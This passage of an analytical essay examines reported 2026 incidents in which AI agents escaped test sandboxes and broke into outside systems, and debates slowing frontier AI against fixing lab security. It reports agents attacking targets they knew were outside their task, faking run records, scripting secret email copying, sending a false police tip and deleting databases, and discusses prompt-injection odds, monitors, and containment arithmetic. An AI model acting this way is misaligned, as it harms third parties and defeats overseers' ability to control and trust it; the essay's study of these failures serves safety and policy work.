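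The most important assumption is that the slowdown doesn't slow the safeguard too. If a lab halves the pace of everything, so that the safeguard takes twelve months and the horizon doubles every eight, the horizon still grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the safeguard is ready, and the lab has gained nothing. The factor is also the same if AI makes capability and safety research both twice as fast. A slowdown helps only if capability work slows more than safety work, for example because the lab moves people and chips from capability to safety.

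### The forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet

In his essay, Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months another swarm of agents, with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment, could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow further if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The forecast covers March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

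Amodei carefully says "could be capable" and calls it a worry. Press accounts were less careful. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) presents the worry as a rogue takeover that could come in as little as six months. That forecast would come true only if an AI had the ability to take over and also used it.

The half of the argument about skill is easier to believe. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold it calls "critical" for cyberattacks. Business Standard explains that, with the necessary tools and access, Astra could therefore find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing every step. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will also grow 2.8-fold to eightfold over Amodei's 6 to 12 months.

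But the time horizon measures how long a task a single agent can finish, and there is no agreed way to convert that into the number of systems a thousand cooperating agents could seize and hold. In July OpenAI's agents got into one company and a handful of accounts elsewhere, which is far short of "the entire internet". Defenders will also have better AI by then. Hugging Face's detection system already used AI models, and Amodei himself says in his second essay that such systems are likely to be among the best tools for defence.

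It is harder to judge whether agents would be disposed to build a persistent botnet, which would have to survive attempts to shut it down. The July agents were looking for clues to how a test was scored, not trying to gain lasting control of other people's machines. More capable agents might work out that computers beyond the lab's reach would help them with their task, and seize some for that reason. That would be a new kind of behaviour, although Amodei's phrase "a similar level of misalignment" makes it sound like the same kind.

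Anthropic has not always described the fault in the same way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that the company told Congress its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back. If the letter was right, much of the fault lay in network settings, which a lab can correct in days, and a more capable model need not have the same fault. In the September essay, Amodei puts part of the blame on training. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports him as saying that imperfect filtering of broken training environments contributed to the incidents at Anthropic. A broken environment can teach a model to cheat, since a task with no honest solution rewards only dishonest ones, and the model may cheat again in the next test.

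Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the world would know the essay was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an election-season trick. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. A company that wants to sell shares has reasons to make its product sound powerful. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show whether agents could build such a botnet.

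The forecast is probably the weakest part of the essay, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A swarm that caused a hundredth of the damage Amodei describes would still cost billions of dollars. That would only require agents to keep getting better at breaking into computers, and some of them to keep attacking when they know it is outside their task, as some did in July. Both are much better supported than a seizure of the internet within a year.

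### What the labs would do with the time

Amodei says a slowdown would be pointless unless labs used the time well. According to The Indian Express, he wants to spend it on "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and more testing. In a fixed number of months, a lab could make much more progress on some of these than on others.

Operational excellence involves much of the same work as the repairs that security practitioners want, and engineers already know how to do most of it. They could finish a good part in a year, though they might need more staff and authority as much as more time. A slower pace would still help, because each new model brings new tools and tests that somebody has to secure.

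Nobody can say when interpretability research will let us understand the models. Infobae quotes Amodei admitting that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside them. More testing is of limited use when a model can tell it is being tested. The labs would need better kinds of test, and developing those is also a research problem.

Such research may not need newer models. Amodei dismisses the models of 2023 as too weak for the purpose but calls today's "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a lab has plenty to study without training anything stronger. The July incident supports him. Researchers already have the models and the records, and they could spend a long time studying why hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as wrong.

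But Amodei's argument about 2023 may also apply to today's research. If labs had stopped in 2023, researchers would never have seen agents organise themselves on a message board, because the models of the time couldn't do it. The models of 2028 may have faults that today's can't show, and a researcher then could dismiss work on 2026 models just as Amodei dismisses work on 2023 models. This is a reason to prefer slow steps to a complete stop, but not to hurry, since nobody has come close to explaining the models that already exist.

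More capable models are also tools for safety research, so slowing their development slows that research a little. Labs that hope to have AI do much of the alignment work have an incentive to reach such models early and pause there. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is really following this strategy, racing to the most capable AI it believes it can control and then using up its lead on alignment research before going on. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then. A lab could fix a sandbox in a month, but it could hardly develop a science of what models are thinking in that time.

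Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gained two or three days, and at that rate a lab would need well over a hundred such delays to gain one year. The measures labs have taken on their own are far too small for the purpose Amodei gives them, even if labs use all the extra time well.

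Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough in any case. He doesn't believe researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people, even with AI to help them. Mowshowitz concedes that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. He objects to extending that claim to much more powerful systems, which he says Amodei does without really arguing for it.

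### Staff, scientists and the public

Lab employees made this argument before chief executives did. At the end of July they published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which gave Amodei's essay its slogan. Two resignations from Anthropic then drew wider attention. Jon Benton left around the end of August and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, a scientist, resigned in early September, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

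Coxon's post spread far beyond the industry. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that the musicians Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were sharing it, and that earlier public anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled agents. Infobae compared Coxon's reasons with Amodei's essay, which came out days later, and found that their diagnoses matched point by point. The two men differ on the remedy, because Amodei doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

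Benton's and Coxon's complaints call for different responses from labs. A company that spends too little on safety could correct that without slowing down, by hiring more people for safety work or giving that work more chips. If the whole race is the problem, a larger safety budget at one company won't fix it.

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that his company's research results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. In his view, the industry would then have to ensure that alignment and monitoring kept up with the acceleration, or coordinate to slow down if they did not. Amodei believes that these safeguards have already fallen behind.

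Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a similar case in July. He warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them. He proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

Another argument for slowing down is that legislatures, courts and schools take years to adapt, and AI is advancing faster than that. This would be a problem even if every model did exactly what its developers wanted, and work on sandboxes wouldn't solve it. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks AI is already moving too fast for public institutions and may become too fast for its creators.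 According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans say it is moving too fast.

### The case for a full halt

Some people consider pacing much too weak. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Sanders compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

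The comparison assumes that everyone knows where the cliff is. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, colleagues of Lifland's at the AI Futures Project, argue for strong measures because, they say, scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine how dangerous a model might become. In their view, judging models one at a time is therefore bound to fail and, worse, could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a more limited complaint about Amodei's later proposals. He thinks the suggested waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

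Lifland wants an American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China were determined to race ahead regardless, he would resume development, but as slowly as the United States could without losing.

Rodriguez points out that labs could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones, which science and business have barely begun to exploit. But people would lose the benefits that better models would have brought. That loss is one of the reasons Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, rejects a pause.

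Leicht's objection is more tactical. He thinks halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets a country go faster when it is comfortable with its security and slower when it isn't. He admits that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. It would also require someone who can tell when a country should be comfortable with its security. On this point the evidence from Astra favours the advocates of a halt, because the testers could not say whether the model was safe, so nobody could have applied a rule that let labs proceed with safe models.

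Advocates of a halt still have to say when it would end. The Sanders–Casar bill would end its pause once federal regulations exist, and Congress could bring that about long before anyone knows how to align a more powerful model. Lifland expects that the slowdown would need to last many years.

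## The argument that security and operations should come first

Some security practitioners were not surprised by the break-ins of 2026. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said that one of his team's agents had escaped in 2019. According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, the agent was running on a co-founder's home network when it found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it out, and it began scanning other systems. Antani said the labs' "fear-mongering" was causing "a collective eye roll" among practitioners. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing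 safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

The argument for fixing security and operations first has five parts. The incidents came from known kinds of negligence. Known precautions would have prevented them. Labs can adopt those precautions sooner and more reliably than anyone can arrange a slowdown. Slowing down would do nothing about models that already exist. And the precautions will keep working as models improve.

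Most people who make this argument defend only part of it. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, blames "a sandbox with a hole, and a system that appears to have been unmonitored". Jen Waltz, a security consultant, adds that the AI used old kinds of attack, only faster than its operators could react. Both were advising companies on how to protect themselves, and neither takes a position in the article on how fast labs should improve their models. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, comes closer to taking one. SC Media (2026) reported from the August conferences that he compared AI to a tsunami that nobody can stop and wants policies that guide its development instead.

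daveshap, in *AI Escapes Containment (But it doesn't matter)*, comes closest to the whole argument. AI makes attacks cheaper and faster, on this account, but narrow permissions, separated networks and good logging still work, and companies that do them badly will just suffer for it sooner. Martin Alderson, a blogger who was already writing about the problems of sandboxing agents in January, agrees that the labs neglected the basics but is less sure they have learned their lesson.

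### How familiar the mistakes were

Alderson thinks the labs' habits explain the neglect. Their researchers make models safer with training and filters, neither of which works every time. In ordinary security, the fix for a known hole has to work every time. Alderson's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. A fix that stopped 99.99% of attempts would leave the form vulnerable, because the attacker can keep trying.

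Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the company had "largely solved" the threat of prompt injection in practice. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will follow them. On the benchmark Cherny attached, attacks on the best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 2% of the time when the attacker had 15 tries. If the tries are independent, an attacker needs about 515 of them for an even chance of success, since 0.98^(515/15) is about 0.5. This is close to Alderson's rough figure of 500. Software can easily make that many tries, so Alderson is right that nobody should call the problem solved, although a lab can't patch a model's judgement the way it patches a web form.

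Known precautions would clearly have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, since somebody only had to check that a network was closed. This is less obvious for OpenAI, whose agents found flaws that nobody knew about. But a precaution can also stop an attack after its first step. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious scanning to the evaluation it came from. If OpenAI had then suspended its cyber tests until it understood what the agents were doing, the break-in would very probably not have happened.

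Mogull was not quite right to suppose that the system was "unmonitored". Alderson makes the better point that the monitoring worked but the run continued anyway, and asks whether anyone at the labs listens when security staff say to stop. According to OpenAI, though, the on-call responders themselves advised that the run could continue, and nobody overruled them. Hiring better security staff and deferring to them might not have helped unless the lab also had a rule about when a run must stop.

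False alarms make such decisions harder. Alderson points out that people stop believing a system if nine out of ten of its alerts turn out to be nothing. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

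### Security failure or alignment failure

People who blame the agents themselves don't accept that negligence explains the break-ins. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* says the incidents have revived an old disagreement in AI safety between researchers who work on alignment and those who focus on external control.

Mowshowitz grants that infrastructure and supervision failed badly at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he thinks it matters more that the agents attempted the attacks at all. In his view, a model has failed as soon as it attacks a target it should know is real, even if a barrier stops it. He also complains that Claude never alerted Anthropic to the internet access it wasn't supposed to have, in any of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Claude may not have noticed the connection in most of those runs, but it did in some,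 and according to Straight Arrow News, older Claude models continued their attacks after realising they had broken the rules of the test.

Some people who argue for security first ignore the agents' own role. daveshap writes that the AI "just did what it was told to do", which is wrong about the Hugging Face attack, because those agents knew that it was outside their task. Practitioners also describe agents that tried to escape. Evan Peña of the security start-up Armadin told Axios that one agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, a simulated computer, after reasoning that the flag it wanted might be on the system underneath. His team had to give its agents rules of engagement and more context as well as guardrails, and that is partly work on what an agent tries to do.

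Anthropic has been on both sides of this dispute. In an August 10 letter to the company about its three July cases, Casar (2026) noted that the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic replied by blaming misconfiguration rather than the models' goals, and assured him that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar answered that nobody outside Anthropic could test this while the company withheld the logs.

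By early September the company was conceding more, as the title of TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) indicates. Anthropic later walked back the letter. According to Mowshowitz, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about Anthropic, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better and took responsibility. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the original version, since a wrong network setting is quicker to fix and less embarrassing to admit than a badly trained model.

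The letter was wrong to treat the model's behavior and the misconfigured network as alternative explanations. A break-in like Claude's requires both an agent that oversteps and a barrier that fails to stop it. The misconfiguration therefore isn't evidence of whether the model's training was sound, and proof that the model behaved badly wouldn't excuse the misconfiguration.

Each failure can also lead to the other. Careless operations can produce a worse-aligned model, for example if a reviewer dismisses a warning about a flawed training environment, which can then teach the model to cheat. Safety training can also have unintended effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on November 18 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training meant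 to help models resist prompt injections caused the behaviour.

Some later incidents are hard to blame on containment failures. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary reported in October that Claude had submitted forms it shouldn't have, bypassed restrictions on certain data and used basic software flaws to run commands on outside systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that several of these cases occurred during regular use of agents.

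An agent with permission to use the web is not confined to a sandbox. Anthropic responded by restricting some types of internet access during part of training, and it could restrict more. But an agent that can't fill in a web form is useless for much of the work people want it to do. When an agent needs that access, safety depends mostly on what it tries to do. Negligence explains why agents tried to get into other people's systems much less well than it explains how they got in.

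### Sooner and more surely than a slowdown

A lab can close a network today even if it can't yet explain why its agents misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute showed how quickly a well-run organisation can act. When it detected unusual data transfers on July 28 during tests with live internet access, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. OpenAI needed more than three weeks after its June alert to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The institute deserves credit for its speed, but someone outside the test had to block one agent's harmful code. The agent tried to slip the code into an open-source project, inventing people to vouch for the change, and a human maintainer who had nothing to do with the test turned it down.

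The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to secure their riskiest AI agents now, improve monitoring and recovery within a month, and assign responsibility for AI incidents and rehearse their response within the quarter. A treaty or law to slow frontier development would take far longer. But a lab acting alone can pause work faster than it can fix its security and operations. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it started searching its records.

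The "more surely" part of the argument is harder to defend. Most of these precautions are years old, and some of the richest companies in the industry did not take them. Alderson had not seen either OpenAI or Anthropic promise to run cyber evaluations only on machines with no internet access, which seems the obvious step. Mowshowitz distrusts any plan that depends on people becoming competent. He thinks a plan has to work despite ordinary human foolishness, and that two leading labs have now shown how much of it to expect. But his objection also applies to slowing down, because a company that didn't check whether a test network was closed may not make good use of six extra months.

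### Models that already exist

A slowdown mainly affects models that labs have not finished. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has already released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. According to daveshap, Kimi K3 also had an incident during an evaluation. It discovered that it could still reach the public internet, found the test's code repository and used the information there to help solve the test. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and a person who runs one privately can leave out any filters and monitoring. daveshap advises companies to stop treating AI developers' safety policies as a limit on what attackers can do.

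This is probably the strongest part of the security-first argument, but it does little to support fixing the labs' own security and operations. Improving OpenAI's sandbox would do no more to protect against Kimi K3 than slowing frontier development would. Stronger defences at possible targets, such as hospitals, banks and Hugging Face, would help against both existing and future models.

If freely downloadable models continue to follow the best private ones, slower progress at the frontier this year would probably leave attackers with weaker downloadable models next year. Existing models are therefore a good reason to spend money on defence whatever the labs do, but only a weak argument against slowing down.

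### A middle position from *AI as Normal Technology*

The most detailed attempt to reconcile the two camps is *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026 in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The newsletter is named after a 2025 essay that compared AI to electricity and the internet. That essay predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy, and argued that people could keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The 2026 article applies the same outlook to the break-ins.

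The September essay agrees with the practitioners that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions, and that both known technical methods and existing norms of organisational governance would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It also treats the incidents as primarily a security problem. According to the essay, many AI safety researchers assume that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself because they expect endless dangers to follow from it. The essay instead argues for identifying particular dangers and building defences against each. It treats cyberattacks as the urgent danger because agents can carry them out autonomously, and calls for similar investment against biological risks and risks from military AI.

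The essay disagrees with the practitioners about the future. It argues that labs can't just apply 30-year-old security methods to agents, because AI control is not a solved problem. AI control is the essay's term for measures outside a model that stop the model from doing harm. The methods that would have worked in July may fail against more capable agents unless somebody invests in better ones. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, takes a similar view in Hindustan Times. She wants engineers to adapt existing safeguards, develop new ones and make sure both remain effective as agents improve.

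Conventional access control decides in advance what an account may do. This suits ordinary software, which follows a fixed procedure, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and can do a lot of damage through steps that are each permitted. At Black Hat, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity described a case in which a coding tool running on Claude deleted a company's entire production database, along with the backups, in nine seconds. The system confirmed that the tool was allowed to delete things but didn't check whether the user wanted anything deleted.

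Hanson thinks that governing agents in the old way is like building the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. SC Media's *The AI security control problem* goes further, arguing that AI needs its own security disciplines. Other practitioners disagree. Emily Choi-Greene, who runs the security company ClearlyAI, told an audience in Las Vegas to assume that a model will eventually be manipulated, and so to give each model a narrow job and few tools. She calls this containing failure by design. The principle is old, and it would have limited the damage in Hanson's example, since a coding tool rarely needs the power to delete backups. It works less well for a general assistant, whose job is hard to narrow.

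The newsletter would put money into three areas:

- research on methods for controlling increasingly capable agents;
- work that turns existing research and known techniques into tools that companies can use;
- organisational changes that make sure companies do use them.

The essay argues that extra spending on control would now do more good than extra spending on alignment. Alignment has had most of the attention and money, while security people have regarded control as largely solved, so control has received too little of both. The essay also says policymakers should make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. It recommends separate defences against misuse, because neither alignment nor control stops a user who wants to do harm.

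The essay treats all of this as compatible with slowing down. It proposes standards for organisational governance as a key way to "pace the frontier", a slogan borrowed from Amodei. Under such standards, a lab could go only as fast as its own discipline allowed. This is fairly practical, because an outsider can check whether a company has a rule for stopping a run far more easily than whether its model is aligned.

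The newsletter also lists its own mistakes. Its writers paid too little attention to dangers that arise while labs develop and test models. They underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one area, such as cybersecurity, while lagging in others. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This last mistake matters most here because the security-first argument depends on the same confidence. The 2025 essay said that keeping control needed no technical breakthroughs, whereas the 2026 essay puts research first on its list. This change brings the writers closer to the safety researchers, though they remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

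They think the incidents support another of their earlier claims, that dangerous behaviour will show up gradually, because rogue agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That was true of the known cases, but those would not include agents that hid their tracks well. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months even though there was no attempt to hide it, and in the Hugging Face case some agents had begun to practise faking the records of their own runs. A lab that relies on catching early, clumsy attempts needs to be good at detecting them.

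### How much better containment has to get

Whether precautions will go on working as models improve is partly a matter of arithmetic. The number of breaches that a lab should expect is

expected breaches = *N* × *p* × *q*

where *N* is the number of runs, *p* is the share of runs in which an agent oversteps its task, and *q* is the share of those oversteps that containment misses. Alignment lowers *p* and containment lowers *q*. Security-first advocates are betting that *q* can fall at least as fast as *N* and *p* rise.

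Some figures for *p* come from a UK AI Security Institute test for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The environment was simulated, so no real system was at risk. Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber filters.

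Suppose a lab makes 10,000 runs and its containment misses 1% of oversteps. At Sol's rate, the lab should expect 10,000 × 0.063 × 0.01 = 6.3 breaches, and at Astra's rate, 29.2. To get back to 6.3 with Astra, it would have to cut its miss rate from 1% to about 0.22%, a 4.6-fold improvement. If it also made three times as many runs, it would need about a 14-fold improvement.

If barriers fail independently, their effects multiply, so a lab could achieve a 4.6-fold improvement by adding one barrier that stops just under four fifths of whatever gets past the others. The rate at which agents overstep, *p*, can also rise only another 3.4-fold, from 29.2% to 100% of runs. Any further growth in breaches would have to come from more runs or weaker containment.

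Weaker containment is the bigger worry. The calculation holds *q* at 1% for both models, but a model that is better at attacking other people's systems is probably also better at getting past the lab's barriers. If Astra got through twice as often as Sol, the lab would need a 9.3-fold improvement to keep breaches from increasing. Agents can also share what they find, as they did in July when one posted working credentials and hundreds of others joined in. A lab could then go months without a breach and have hundreds in one day, so the average would be a poor guide to how bad a week could get.

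The test counted only completed attacks, so the 4.6-fold difference mixes the tendency to overstep with the skill to succeed. Sol may have tried nearly as often and failed more. The test's setting affects the rate even more than the model does. Almost nothing restrained Claude in Anthropic's runs, yet only six of the 141,006 ended in a break-in, a rate nearly 7,000 times lower than Astra's in the simulation. Those runs involved other models and tasks, and most gave Claude little reason to attack outside systems. The ratio between two models in the same test is a better guide than either percentage, and multiplying 29.2% by a lab's real number of runs would not reliably predict how many companies its models will break into.

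Alderson's standard also fits this calculation. If a precaution is complete, *q* is zero and *p* stops mattering. For attacks over a network, disconnecting the machine brings *q* close to zero, however skilled the model. A monitor that has to recognise bad behaviour never brings *q* to zero, and it may get worse as agents become better at disguising what they do. The claim that precautions will keep working is therefore safest for those that isolate an agent, but these also make it least useful. Labs build agents to install software, read websites and send messages, and each of these tasks requires access that somebody has to guard.

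### When models are much stronger

Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well before anyone runs out of barriers to add. He uses the name "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" for Amodei's belief that good operations and moderate caution will be enough. His objection therefore applies to Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, as well as to security practitioners.

Mowshowitz argues that every practical sandbox has flaws that nobody has found yet, and that a sufficiently capable model will find them first. He allows that a lab could in theory disconnect its tests completely or watch them continuously, but he doesn't expect labs to do it. He also worries that if a sandbox blocks an attack and nobody looks into it, the lab will miss the warning that its model will attempt attacks, and may then trust the same model with more access. A lab can easily fix part of this problem by having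 every blocked attempt raise an alert, provided that someone reads the alerts.

None of this shows that much stronger systems can't be contained. No one has built such a system, and Mowshowitz is extrapolating from break-ins in which the barriers were bad. But the security-first side is extrapolating too, from decades in which the attackers were people and ordinary programs. The practitioners ought to provide more evidence than they have so far, because if they are wrong, a lab might not find out until its containment has failed.

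The usual reply is that AI strengthens defence as well as attack. Amodei makes this argument himself, and some figures support it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, through Project Glasswing, to look for weaknesses in their own software. By late May the group had about 200 members. The model had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own figures in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Inglis considers the project more important than the model.

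Defenders still have to fix the weaknesses they find, however. daveshap, who otherwise thinks the basics haven't changed, reports that AI-written security patches are still often incomplete or wrong, and that the cost of finding weaknesses is falling faster than the cost of reliably repairing them. Until someone installs the patches, a list of weaknesses is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The same model was evidently good at attack too. Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The agency has not confirmed this.

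Whether AI helps defenders more therefore depends partly on who gets a new model first and how long they have it to themselves. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June. In between, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work, and he says it gave up a good part of its lead by doing so. Amodei is defending his own record, but if he is right, defenders got a head start because Anthropic delayed the general release.

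## What secure operation requires, and how near the labs are to it

Practitioners who want labs to repair their security first mostly have the same few practices in mind. Most of these appear in *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, or in the rules that Anthropic asked its outside testers to accept in August. A lab that followed them would:

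- keep tests and training off the internet unless the task can't do without it;
- give each agent only the access its task needs, through credentials that expire quickly;
- check the environment and the task before each run;
- watch runs as they happen and answer the alerts;
- decide in advance who can stop a run, and when they must;
- rehearse incidents, including the shutdown;
- tell victims, suppliers and the public what went wrong.

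Companies that handle money or medical records already do much of this, but agents make some of it harder than it sounds.

### Isolation and access

Under Anthropic's rules, a cyber test should by default connect to nothing outside except the model itself, and the tester should confirm this before every evaluation. This is close to the fully offline testing that Alderson wanted, though the rules allow other outside access where a test needs it.

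Training is harder to cut off from the internet, because an agent that will use websites for customers has to practise on something like a website. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that training uses many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Nearly every post by the engineer drew five to ten replies about simply disconnecting the models. The engineer still thought the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

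On October 23, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents instead use an "offline world" of saved web pages, and that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". The company will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not described those safeguards.

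OpenAI acknowledged that a model got out of its offline environment on September 20 through a configuration error, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Physically separating the data centres from the internet would rule out that kind of error. But the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that research teams would then have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the extra security would justify the burden for a company doing it alone.

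An agent without internet access can still do damage through whatever else it can reach. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the outside through a shared package service, which OpenAI has since removed from their research environment. Anthropic has also been retiring shared internal services, and has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Alderson finds the new default startling because it implies that the clusters had no good barrier to outgoing traffic before.

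Withholding a system's password keeps an AI agent out even if the agent ignores an instruction to stay away. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told TechTarget that "guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law". The Australian guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

### Checking the test before it starts

Anthropic wants testers to have the model itself look for holes in the sandbox. The model first reads the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one. Testers should also confirm that every task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task tend to look for another way. ExploitGym, for example, had 198 tasks that no model had solved.

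The wording of the instructions also matters. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", which can be false, as it was in the company's July cases. Casar quotes Anthropic's account of one case, in which Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment was real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have contributed to this confusion, but it also counts the model's motivated reasoning as an alignment failure.

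Training environments need the same checks because models learn from them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning and make monitors that read that reasoning less effective. In April, the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults and returned them to use only after repairs.

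To test what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic ran through the same simulations misbehaved as badly. Ordinary training has only a few faulty environments among many good ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm those faults did. It does show that reviewing environments matters for alignment as well as for quality control.

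### Alerts and the authority to stop

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought during many training runs and most of the coding that agents did for its own staff. The monitors did not cover the tests that led to the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is a generous test, since OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

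Paging staff about an alert helps only if they act on it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. On June 27, responders let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not have been a sufficient reason under the new rule.

The rule can take a lot of staff time if the monitor is inaccurate. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert on 1% of them. If each of those 100 false alarms takes the full half hour to dismiss, staff spend 50 hours a day on them, which is more than six eight-hour shifts. If the monitor also catches one real escape a day, 100 of the 101 alerts are false, and staff will be tempted to stop reading them carefully.

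When Anthropic's monitor for cyber tests detects an attempt to escape, it automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. If the monitor is mistaken, Anthropic loses one test run. The company had to modify the monitor for use in training, where models might otherwise learn to evade it. OpenAI also eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

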